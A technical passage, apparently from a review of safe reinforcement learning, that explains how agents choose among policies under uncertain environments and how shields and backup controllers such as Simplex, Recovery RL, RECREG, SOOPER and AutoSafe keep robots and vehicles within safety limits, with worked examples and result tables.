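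$$C_{\text{id}} + (1-\delta)\,C_{\text{right}} + \delta\, C_{\text{wrong}} \le b, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \le \frac{b - C_{\text{id}} - C_{\text{right}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} - C_{\text{right}}}.$$

In the ten-round example, $C_{\text{right}}$ is 0 and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is 10. If identification causes no violations, the permitted error probability is 0.3, as for the sensor in the previous section. If it causes one violation, that probability falls to 0.2. If it causes more than three, no selector is accurate enough.

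The condition must hold in every environment, using that environment's own costs and error probability. A selector that is wrong 5% of the time in E1 and 45% in E2 has an average error rate of 25% but breaks the limit in E2.

The figure of 0.3 also holds only if the agent learns nothing after its choice. If the agent keeps monitoring, it detects a wrong choice at the first violation and switches policy. This lowers $C_{\text{wrong}}$ from 10 to 1, so the agent meets the limit even if its first choice is always wrong. Monitoring is much less useful if the harm comes late and all at once, as when a motor runs normally for an hour and then burns out.

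### How long identification takes

Suppose the agent can watch a signal before the first round. Each reading is independently green with probability 0.6 in E1 and 0.4 in E2, and otherwise red. Every green reading multiplies the odds of E1 by 1.5, and every red one divides them by 1.5.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how informative such a signal is. It is the average amount that one reading adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true environment:

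$$D = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.081.$$

To reach an error probability of $\delta$, the agent needs about $\ln(1/\delta)$ of this evidence, which takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/D$ readings on average. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Elimination in Active Hypothesis Testing*, give this average as a lower limit for any procedure. For an error probability of 1%, the limit is $4.6/0.081$, or about 57 readings.

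Wald's sequential probability ratio test comes close to this figure. It stops as soon as one colour leads by a set number of readings. With a lead of 12, the error is 0.8% and the test takes 59 readings on average. A test that fixes the number of readings in advance and goes with the majority needs more than 130 for an error of 1%, because it can't stop early when the evidence is clear.

The ten-round agent needs much less certainty. It reaches a lead of 3 after about 8 readings, which gives an error of 23%, within the permitted 30%.

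If taking a reading does some harm, the agent must weigh that harm against the risk of a wrong choice. At 0.05 violations per reading, the best rule is to wait for a lead of 6. This takes 25 readings on average and leaves an 8% chance of a wrong choice, for a total of about 2.1 expected violations. At 0.2 violations per reading, even the best rule results in 3.85 expected violations, so the agent can't identify the environment this way and stay within the limit of 3.

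With more than two environments, the one hardest to distinguish from the true one determines how long identification takes. Lin and colleagues' procedure drops an environment once the evidence against it is strong enough, then chooses the observations that best separate the rest. Lowering the threshold for dropping environments saves time but makes the procedure more likely to drop the true one. For each pair of environments, the method also needs at least one observation that distinguishes them. If two environments look identical until an accident happens, data collected before the accident can't separate them.

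### When the informative actions are the dangerous ones

An agent can often choose how informative its next observation will be. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) studies how to make this choice, a problem that goes back to the statistician Herman Chernoff, and lists medical diagnosis and underwater inspection among its applications. Choosing safely is difficult because the most informative action may also be the most harmful.

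A car can test whether a road is icy by braking gently or hard. Suppose the reading from gentle braking is right with probability 0.6 and the reading from hard braking with probability 0.9. Hard braking then has a divergence of 1.76 and needs only two or three readings for an error of 1%, compared with 57 for gentle braking. But if each hard braking causes 0.5 expected violations and each gentle one 0.01, the whole test causes about 1.3 expected violations with hard braking and 0.6 with gentle braking. Gentle braking is safer, although it takes about 22 times as many readings. A designer with a safety limit should therefore compare actions by how much information they give per expected violation.

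Sometimes every informative action is dangerous. Without a signal, the ten-round agent learns only by moving, which it can't risk if the limit is zero. If it can also wait, which is harmless but reveals nothing, it must wait in every round and so never learns which move is safe.

*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) uses a modified form of Wald's test to detect unsafe options, and evaluates an algorithm by how often it picks them. If trying an option is the only way to discover that it is unsafe, the algorithm can't avoid picking unsafe options entirely. The designer can accept a small, limited amount of harm during learning, or get the information where a failure does little harm, for example on a closed test track.

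### Selecting policies by their results

A selector can also choose among policies by their returns, without identifying the environment. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the best of several options has to be found by trying them. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule keeps an average return and a confidence interval for each policy, and always runs the policy whose interval has the highest upper end. That policy either has a high average return or has been tried too little for its return to be estimated precisely.

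Engelen and colleagues tested this rule on their data-centre portfolios in 90 runs, with 30 randomly drawn environments for each of three random seeds. In each iteration, the selector ran one policy for 100 steps. With ten policies, it identified the best one in about half the runs after 10,000 iterations, or a million steps. The loss of value was minimal because the policies it mistook for the best were almost as good. Smaller portfolios took less time.

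This result is reassuring about reward but not about safety, because the test had no safety limit. One policy can violate such a limit while another with almost the same return meets it. A UCB selector learns only about the policy it is running, whereas a selector with a model of each environment can learn about all the environments at once, as the ten-round agent does from a single move.

Trying the policies in turn can break the limit. Suppose the ten-round agent tries each of its two policies for one episode in E1. "Always left" has 0 violations and "always right" has 10, so the average is 5 per episode, over the limit of 3. If there were 20 actions and only one were safe, the agent could go through 19 episodes with 10 violations each before finding the safe one.

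Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, avoid this by mixing each candidate with a cautious policy that is safe in all environments. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one of the two at random. The method proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the candidate with the highest predicted reward, but at first runs only the cautious policy.
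2. It compares the observed reward and safety cost with the values predicted for the environment that the candidate was prepared for.
3. If they differ by more than chance and the known errors can explain, it drops the candidate and selects the next one.
4. Otherwise, it gives the candidate a larger share of the episodes and repeats the comparison.

Suppose the cautious policy has 1 expected violation in every environment and the candidate might have as many as 10. With a limit of 3 expected violations, the agent can run the candidate in at most two ninths of episodes, since $\tfrac{2}{9}\times 10 + \tfrac{7}{9}\times 1 = 3$. Once the data show that the candidate has at most 4 expected violations, its share can rise to two thirds.

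Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the agent runs meets the limit in expectation, though the agent may still draw an unsafe candidate in a single episode. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $1/\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is the cautious policy's margin below the limit, so halving the margin at least quadruples the number of samples. They also prove that in the hardest cases no algorithm can do substantially better. In a small grid world, their method learned faster than three other safe methods.

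### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

Another approach improves one policy as the agent learns more about the environment, rather than keeping separate candidates. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, SBSRL, for systems with continuous states and actions. It represents the uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action.

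The method first draws $M$ possible models of the environment. Before each episode, it searches the policies that stay under a slightly tightened limit in all $M$ models for the one with the highest predicted reward. After the episode, the new data narrow the margins of error, and the method adjusts any model that falls outside them. As the models become more alike, it becomes easier to stay under the limit in all of them, and the agent can choose more rewarding policies.

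The guarantee requires at least one of the $M$ models to be close to the true environment. If a randomly drawn model has a 1% chance of being close enough, then 299 models will include a close one with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean test draws. For a complicated system, that chance can be far smaller, so the number of models needed in theory can be far larger. Vignola and colleagues report that many fewer are enough in practice.

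SBSRL also requires each new policy to visit states where the model's uncertainty is still high enough. The agent therefore explores only when it would learn too little from the most rewarding safe policy. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, little is left to learn and training stops.

With high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the limit, and training ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies, but the agent may never reach other safe policies. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, but if it starts with a route on the left and changes it gradually, it can't get to a route on the right without trying one that hits the obstacle.

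In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training and earned almost optimal rewards. A version that checked safety only in the average model broke the limit in both tasks. In a third test, a remote-controlled race car had to drive around tyres, using a model that Vignola and colleagues had prepared with recorded drives. SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed safe, while the average-model version had higher collision costs. The theorem doesn't cover this test because the car used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process.

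Both SBSRL and the mixing method of Ni and Kamgarpour require the designer to already have a policy that is safe, with a margin, in every environment considered possible at the start. If no such policy exists, neither method can begin. They are useful for replacing a safe policy that earns little reward with a better one.

Learning can still solve an infeasible problem if a cautious policy is safe for long enough to identify the environment. In the ten-round example, tossing a coin in the first round is enough. Designers should therefore check whether a starting policy is safe throughout the identification phase, and count its cost in $C_{\text{id}}$.

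### Planning with beliefs

The selectors described so far follow fixed rules for when to gather evidence and when to commit to a policy. Bayes-adaptive planning instead calculates when to do each. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how to do this by adding the history of observations to the state. The history determines the agent's belief about its environment, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose states combine the physical situation with what the agent knows. An optimal policy for this MDP takes an informative action exactly when the expected future benefit outweighs the immediate reward it gives up.

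In the ten-round example, suppose E1 and E2 are equally likely and the agent keeps monitoring, so that a wrong first move causes one violation. One reading of the green and red signal lowers the expected number of violations from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent should accept up to 0.1 violations in exchange for it. A second reading alone doesn't help, because the agent does the same thing if it agrees with the first and is back at even odds if it disagrees. But if the agent takes a third reading whenever the first two disagree, the expected number falls to 0.352. This plan is worthwhile at 0.03 violations per reading, but a selector that looks only one reading ahead would not find it.

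Planning over beliefs about the environment is computationally difficult. With ten environments and probabilities in steps of 1%, each physical state has about four trillion possible beliefs. Engelen and colleagues note that this kind of planning is intractable outside narrow special cases, so they prepare their policies in advance.

A Bayes-optimal policy does well on average over the prior but may be unsafe in some environments. One remedy is to make the planner risk-averse. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), this protects against both uncertainty about the environment and unlucky outcomes within it. The protection still depends on the prior, because a planner whose prior gives E2 almost no probability may do little to guard against it.

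*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) approximates this kind of planning with neural networks. One network summarises the agent's history to stand in for the belief. Another estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe from now on if it takes a given action with its current knowledge. When this estimate is too low, a separate safety policy selects the action instead.

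In two experiments with the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the agent had to work out which direction or how fast to run while staying under a speed limit. The method had almost no violations and earned competitive rewards, while a standard Lagrangian method kept breaking the limit. But the hidden task affected only the reward. The robot's body and the speed limit stayed the same throughout each experiment, so a policy that was safe in one task was safe in all of them. The tests therefore don't show how the method handles environments with conflicting safety requirements.

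*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for environments whose dynamics vary. The method infers properties such as friction or gravity from recent transitions, predicts the risk of each proposed action, and blocks the action if the risk is too high after allowing for prediction error. In simulated robot tasks, it achieved a better trade-off between reward and safety than other methods, including with dynamics it hadn't encountered in training.

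### The danger of the switch itself

Even if every policy in the portfolio is safe on its own, switching between them may not be. A car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but if its selector keeps switching between a policy that goes left and one that goes right, the car may drive straight into the obstacle.

The same can happen without any obstacle. Suppose two measurements, $x$ and $y$, describe a machine, and neither may exceed 3. At every step, policy A sets $x$ to $2y$ and $y$ to 0, while policy B sets $y$ to $2x$ and $x$ to 0. Starting from $x = y = 1$, either policy alone brings both measurements to zero in two steps, and neither measurement exceeds 2. If A and B alternate, the larger measurement doubles at every step and exceeds the limit at the second, when it reaches 4.

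Switching between policies can also break a limit on total violations, even if each policy meets the limit on its own. Suppose the limit is 3 violations over ten rounds. One policy causes 3 in the first five rounds and none in the last five, and another does the reverse. An agent that switches from the first to the second halfway through causes 6. Before switching, the selector must therefore add the violations so far to those expected under the new policy.

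When limits must hold at every step, the agent can switch policies only in states from which both policies would stay safe. The car can change its plan while it is far enough from the obstacle to pass on either side, but once it is too close to change sides, it has to keep to its current route. These states must be safe in every environment that the evidence hasn't yet excluded. Otherwise, the agent may switch on an icy road in a state that is safe only on a dry one.

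Another remedy is a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, calculate it for systems with known dynamics. They assume that under every policy, the size of the state after $t$ steps is at most $\kappa\rho^t$ times its initial size, plus a constant $\beta W$ for outside disturbances. Here $\kappa \ge 1$ allows for growth at the start, and $\rho < 1$ describes how fast the state then shrinks. The state stays bounded if each policy runs for at least $\tau$ steps, where

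$$\tau > \frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

With $\kappa = 4$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this means at least 14 steps. The state may still become large, since the bound allows disturbances to contribute up to $48\,\beta W$. A dwell time of 20 steps lowers this to about $9\,\beta W$. A designer therefore has to compare the bound with the safety limit. A longer dwell time also makes the agent keep a wrong policy for longer, which raises $C_{\text{wrong}}$.

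Nakamura and colleagues combine the dwell time with a selector that learns about every policy at each step. It uses the latest transition to calculate the effect of the disturbance and the cost each of the other policies would have incurred. Policies with lower total costs get a higher probability, and the selector switches only as often as changes in these probabilities require. This method uses data efficiently, but every candidate policy must keep the system stable on its own.

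If the dynamics are unknown, the necessary dwell time is unknown too. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) estimates it from data for linear systems and bounds the error. In one of the paper's motivating examples, a patient's blood pressure may rise if a doctor switches drugs before the first has had time to work, even if each drug would be suitable on its own. *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) allows candidates that destabilise the system, as long as at least one candidate, not known in advance, stabilises it. The paper proves that the system stays stable overall, but the agent may have to try some bad candidates first, so the result doesn't guarantee that the system stays within any particular safety limit.

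A designer can make switching safe by building every policy to keep the system within the same safe set of states. Any sequence of switches is then safe because no policy leaves the set. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) tests this idea on a quadcopter. None of 40 flights ended unsafely, even though a selector that chose at random among the safe settings switched an average of 987 times per flight. Forty flights without an unsafe ending rule out only failure rates above about 7%, so the case for safety rests mainly on how the policies were built. A shared safe set may not exist when environments conflict.

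### If the environment changes or lies outside the set

A selector that weighs all past evidence equally reacts slowly when the environment changes. After 100 readings of the green and red signal in E1, green leads by about 20. If the environment then becomes E2, the lead takes about another 100 readings to disappear, and until then the selector favours the wrong policy. Capping the lead at 12 shortens the delay to about 50 readings. A lower cap shortens it further, but an unlucky run of readings is then more likely to cause a needless switch.

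*Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate* (2024) resets the selector's weights whenever the system changes. This discards outdated evidence at once, but the designer needs a way to detect the change, and each change requires a new identification phase. If detection takes 50 steps and the wrong policy causes 0.02 violations per step, each change causes one expected violation. A total limit of three expected violations then allows at most three changes, even if the agent is otherwise safe.

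Average violation rates can hide the risk of violations after the environment changes. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures violations by the time since the last change. An agent without a safety constraint had a higher probability of violations at several points after a change. The paper's method reduced violations soon after changes, though the size of the reduction depended on how often the environment changed.

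The true environment may also lie outside the set. The belief then usually concentrates on whichever environment in the set fits the data best, even if it fits badly. Suppose the signal is really green 52% of the time, but the set contains only environments where it is green 60% or 40% of the time. After about 300 readings, green will lead by about 12, and the selector will assign over 99% probability to the 60% environment. These probabilities only compare the two environments with each other, so one can be high even when both environments are wrong.

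A separate check of whether each candidate environment fits the data can reveal that the true environment is not in the set. In the environment where 60% of readings are green, 300 readings should include about 180 green ones, but the agent has seen only about 156, a shortfall of nearly three standard deviations. The method of Ni and Kamgarpour includes such a check and drops a candidate when the results don't match that candidate's predictions. If it has dropped every candidate, the true environment is probably not in the set.

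An agent may discover that its assumed set of environments is wrong only when it is too late to find a safe policy. Suppose the ten-round agent assumes that it is in E1 or E2 but is really in E4, where both actions always cause a violation. It goes left, has a violation, concludes that it is in E2 and goes right. It then has a second violation, which is impossible in both E1 and E2 and so shows that its set was wrong. The agent has now used two of its three permitted violations, and every move in the remaining eight rounds will cause another. Only an action outside its portfolio, such as shutting down, can keep it within the limit.

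## Handing control to a backup policy

Suppose each move left or right in the ten-round example earns a reward of 1, and the agent can also shut down in any round, which earns nothing and causes no violation in any environment. The agent follows some policy until it has had 3 violations, then shuts down for the remaining rounds. It never exceeds the limit of 3, even in E4, where both moves are always harmful and no policy was safe without the shutdown action.

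This approach generally pairs a main policy that pursues reward with a backup policy that only has to keep the system safe. Before each action, a monitor predicts whether the main policy's choice could lead to a state from which the backup can no longer keep the system safe. If so, the backup acts instead.

In the example, the limit holds in every run, not only on average, and would hold even if an opponent picked the environment after seeing each move. But the agent may not finish the task. If it always goes left, it makes all ten moves in E1 but only three in E2 or E4. If it changes direction after a violation, it makes all ten moves in E1 and E2 and stops early only in E4. With a limit of zero, the monitor would have to reject even the first move, because either direction might be harmful, and the agent would get no reward.

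### When a backup guarantees safety

The backup must be safe in every environment of the uncertainty set, from every state in which the monitor may call it. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of states from which the backup stays safe in all these environments. The system must start in $\mathcal{R}$, and the monitor may accept an action only if it leads to a state in $\mathcal{R}$ in every environment. Every accepted action then leaves the system in $\mathcal{R}$, so when the monitor rejects an action, the backup can take over and keep the system safe for as long as necessary. This argument assumes nothing about the main policy, which can be an untested neural network.

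When the limit applies to total harm, the monitor adds the harm so far, the most harm the next action could cause, and the most harm the backup could cause afterwards. The sum must stay within the limit. For example, if stopping could cause one violation, the ten-round agent would have to stop after its second violation instead of its third.

A backup policy can't help if no history-dependent policy is safe, but it can help when safety conflicts only with finishing the task. A drone may be unable to deliver its parcel safely in all weather, but it can land and abandon the delivery. Abandoning the task doesn't work if the task is itself one of the constraints, as with the patrolling robot of Ding and colleagues, which had to spend time in certain areas.

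The guarantee also fails if stopping is dangerous in some environment, as when a car halts in its lane on an icy motorway. Suppose the ten-round example has another environment, E5, where stopping causes a violation in every remaining round. An agent that stops from the start then has 10 violations in E5. Stopping is now safe only in some environments, so it no longer qualifies as a backup.

Even a good backup fails if the monitor switches to it too late. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the example of a car already too close to an obstacle to stop. In the earlier cruise-control example, a car closing at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road and 200 metres on ice. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car gets 2 metres closer between checks. The backup must therefore take over at 27 metres on a dry road, but at 202 metres if the road might be icy.

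### From Simplex to Recovery RL

The arrangement comes from control engineering. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, certified controller backs up a complex one that is hard to certify. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a group that includes Sha, use a version for learned policies. They design a linear controller from an approximate model and compute an ellipsoid of states that the controller never leaves. The safety margin is

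$$\Delta(s) = 1 - s^\top P s,$$

where $s$ is the deviation from a resting point and the matrix $P$ defines the ellipsoid. The margin is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge. The backup takes over when the margin falls to a chosen threshold.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this approach shielding. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, credits Alshiekh and colleagues with introducing it in 2018. Their shield checked each action against rules written in formal logic, and needed a model of everything in the environment that mattered for safety. For continuous systems, one can compute the largest safe region in advance, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Model predictive shielding avoids this computation by simulating the backup policy after each proposed action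 and checking that it reaches a region known to be safe. The original version requires a system with no randomness and exact knowledge of how it behaves.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) learns both the monitor and the backup policy from data. The monitor is a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after each action. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to lower that estimate takes over. The monitor and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded violations, which the researchers produced deliberately, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance.

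Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times in a test where a physical robot arm had to avoid obstacles using camera images. But the method has no formal guarantee. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the monitor had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't avoid the violation.

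### Shielding with a Gaussian process

Goodall's method makes the takeover test depend on how uncertain the model is. It starts with a linear backup and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. A Gaussian process learns how the system responds to actions. Each decision then has three steps:

1. The model predicts the result of the main policy's proposed action, followed by up to $N$ steps under the backup.
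2. For each step, it gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$. The ellipsoid is larger where disturbances are stronger or data are scarcer.
3. The main policy acts only if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies entirely within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup acts.

In a poorly explored region, the ellipsoids may be so large that the action fails the test even though the most likely path is safe. Calculating the ellipsoids directly avoids a great deal of sampling. By the same formula as for test environments, a monitor that relied on sampling would need about 46,000 safe simulated runs per decision to rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. The direct calculation is still slow. On a cart-pole task, Goodall measured 0.7 seconds per decision with a look-ahead of 5 steps and 6.5 seconds with 100.

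The guarantee adds up the risks of the individual steps, so with $\epsilon_t = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, the agent stays safe throughout with probability at least 90%. The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the true values fall within the model's margins of error, and that the predictions are close to Gaussian. In the obstacle tasks, predictions 12 or more steps ahead consistently failed a statistical test for being Gaussian, though with 5,000 samples such a test can detect even small deviations.

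The proof also assumes that a backup policy and its invariant set are already available. If the environment is uncertain, the invariant set must be valid in every environment in the uncertainty set, so the designer has to solve this part of the robust problem beforehand. This is easier than finding a policy that does the whole task safely in every environment, because the backup only has to keep the system near a resting point.

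Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. By the end of training, it was safe in every test. Among the methods that were always safe, it had the highest or joint highest return in seven tasks. The table compares its average return with those of DMPS, a form of model predictive shielding that uses the exact dynamics, and PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method without a backup.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | PPO-Lag | Safety probability, PPO-Lag |
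|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 171.0 | 81.1% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | 73.2 | 88.4% |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 0% |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 | 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 | 0% |

Both shields were always safe in these tasks once training ended. Early in training, however, the Gaussian-process shield allowed some violations because the model's error margins weren't yet reliable. A designer who can't accept any violations would have to calibrate the model on safe data first.

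### Learned backups and rules about history

RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, learns the backup by training a policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. It covers any regular safety property, meaning a rule whose violations a machine with finitely many internal states can detect, so the rules can depend on history. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, but the current screen doesn't show how many steps remain. In environments small enough to list every state, the method adds such information to the state, for instance as a counter, so the policy needs no memory of its own. The deep-learning version for Seaquest instead relies on a learned model that summarises what has happened so far.

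RECREG's monitor estimates the risk of taking an action and then immediately handing control to the backup, as the condition for a guarantee requires. Recovery RL's monitor instead estimates the risk of continuing with the main and recovery policies combined, so a reckless main policy can make an action look dangerous even if the backup could easily handle the result.

How soon the guarantee applies depends on what the designer knows. If the transition probabilities are known and the backup is safe enough from every starting state, the required safety probability holds from the start of training. If the method has to estimate the transitions, the proof requires on the order of

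$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 |S| \log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

visits to every combination of state and action. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps within which a dangerous action reveals its risk, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With $H = 10$ and $\epsilon' = 0.01$, the squared factor alone is a million. The agent would have to try dangerous actions very many times before the guarantee protected it from them. A version that doesn't estimate the transitions has a guarantee only in the limit of endless training.

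In small test environments, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases. With known transitions, it earned more reward than ProbShield, another shielding method with formal guarantees, in all four tasks where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. The deep-learning version earned more reward than the other methods in Seaquest and had few violations, but its safety guarantee depends on the learned model being accurate.

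### A cautious policy as the backup during learning

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a backup that can already do the task, though not well. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a conservative policy from a simulator or recorded data, which they call the prior policy (unrelated to a prior over environments). The agent tries to improve on this policy while learning in the real environment.

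The prior policy must be robustly safe, meaning that it keeps its expected safety cost within the limit in every model the designer considers possible at the start. Wendl and colleagues also assume that, from every state, it causes no more expected harm than the best policy that respects the limit. Their method doesn't require an emergency stop that works in any state. Some earlier work assumes one, which they consider restrictive. For example, a race car at full speed can't stop instantly, but it may be able to take a wider route around an obstacle.

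At step $t$, the main policy's action $a_t$ goes ahead only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \bar{Q}(s_t, a_t) < b,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted harm so far and $b$ is the limit. $\bar{Q}(s_t, a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the prior policy takes over after this action. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty at each step. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the main policy can stay in control for longer.

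Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also prove that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The proofs assume smooth dynamics and reliable margins of error. The practical version estimates its uncertainty from an ensemble of neural networks, which may not meet these assumptions.

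In five simulated tasks, the prior policy was trained with altered dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the limits throughout learning in all five, and performed at least as well as any other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit in a task with camera images, and in one where the prior policy was trained on 2 million recorded steps.

SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five repetitions on a physical race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, while keeping measured costs within the limit. But like SBSRL, it can't start without a robustly safe policy.

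### Lost reward and reliance on the backup

The backup can take over even when the main policy could have coped, because the monitor checks only whether the backup could cope with the next state. In Goodall's hopping task, the backup could stabilise the robot only within a small region, and the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot still earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright. In the cart-pole task with a target speed, the shielded agent earned less than a fifth as much reward as the unsafe Lagrangian method.

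A larger uncertainty set causes more needless takeovers, because the backup must handle every environment in the set. A car that can't rule out ice has to brake 202 metres away even when the road is dry. Identifying the environment during operation can reduce needless takeovers if the car rules out ice before it gets that close.

The main policy may also learn to rely on the backup. If training gives it credit for what happens after a takeover, dangerous proposals can look harmless. Recovery RL records the main policy's proposed action as if the agent had carried it out, so that the policy can connect its proposals with their results. Without this step, the agent rarely completed its task. But recording actions this way may teach the policy that driving towards a wall is acceptable because the backup always brakes.

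Later methods discourage the agent from proposing actions that will be rejected. RECREG gives every rejected action a value of zero, which is the lowest possible value because the method assumes that rewards are never negative. SOOPER ends a simulated run when the prior policy takes over and credits the agent only with the reward that policy is expected to earn. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely earn more than the prior policy would.

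Goodall's method also ends simulated runs at the first unsafe step, but the main policy was still unsafe on its own at the end of training. The operator of such a system therefore has to keep the backup running after training, and a fault in the monitor or backup would leave an unsafe policy in control.

### Blending instead of switching

Abrupt handovers can also disrupt learning. When the backup takes over, different unsafe proposals all lead to the same action, so the main policy gets little information about which proposal was better. Cao and colleagues show this with a cart that balances a pole. The backup steers the cart to the centre, while the main policy has to hold it either at the centre or 0.1 or 0.2 metres from it. With abrupt handovers and an off-centre target, the rate of takeovers stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the estimates of future reward became unstable.

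Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\tilde\Delta)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

Here $\tilde\Delta$ is the safety margin, rescaled to run from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at the switching threshold. The backup's share $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. The agent learns the parameter $p$, which sets how late the backup comes in. At half the margin, the backup's share is 38% if $p = 1$, but under 1% if $p = 10$. Blending also reduces random exploration near the threshold, since it multiplies the main policy's randomness by $1-\lambda$.

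A blend of two safe actions can be unsafe, for instance if one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. AutoSafe therefore keeps a hard switch that gives the backup full control at the threshold. Cao and colleagues also derive a formula for limiting the probability of an unsafe action, but they use it only to guide the design and don't calculate it during operation. The formal guarantee thus comes from the same switch as in Simplex, and the blending doesn't change it.

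They tested both methods with different thresholds on a simulated quadrotor and a four-legged robot. Each cell gives the average return, with the average number of violations in brackets:

| Threshold | Quadrotor, AutoSafe | Quadrotor, Simplex | Four-legged robot, AutoSafe | Four-legged robot, Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498.0 (1.0) | 142.9 (53.6) | 3,484.7 (1.0) | 1,558.6 (1.4) |
| 0.25 | 564.0 (0.2) | 13.9 (30.4) | 2,549.6 (0.6) | 2,072.8 (0.6) |
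| 0.5 | 740.8 (0) | 17.5 (50.0) | 2,015.2 (0) | 1,880.5 (0.2) |
| 0.75 | 693.8 (0) | 22.7 (0) | 1,479.2 (0) | 1,969.6 (0) |
| 1 (backup only) | 9.9 (0) | 11.2 (0) | 1,416.6 (0) | 1,416.6 (0) |

AutoSafe never had more violations than Simplex, and on the quadrotor its return was much higher at every threshold below 1. For the four-legged robot, raising AutoSafe's threshold from 0 to 0.5 eliminated the violations but reduced the return by about 40%. Cao and colleagues' main results, with no violations in either task, match the figures for a threshold of 0.5, although an appendix gives 0 as the default.

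A threshold of 0 is risky for both methods because the monitor checks only the current state. A system just inside the ellipsoid may leave it before the next check, and the backup must then take over in a state where its safety is unproven. If the margin can shrink by up to 0.1 per step in the worst environment, the threshold must be at least 0.1. The ellipsoid must also be valid in every environment, which is hard to ensure when the ellipsoid comes from a single approximate model.
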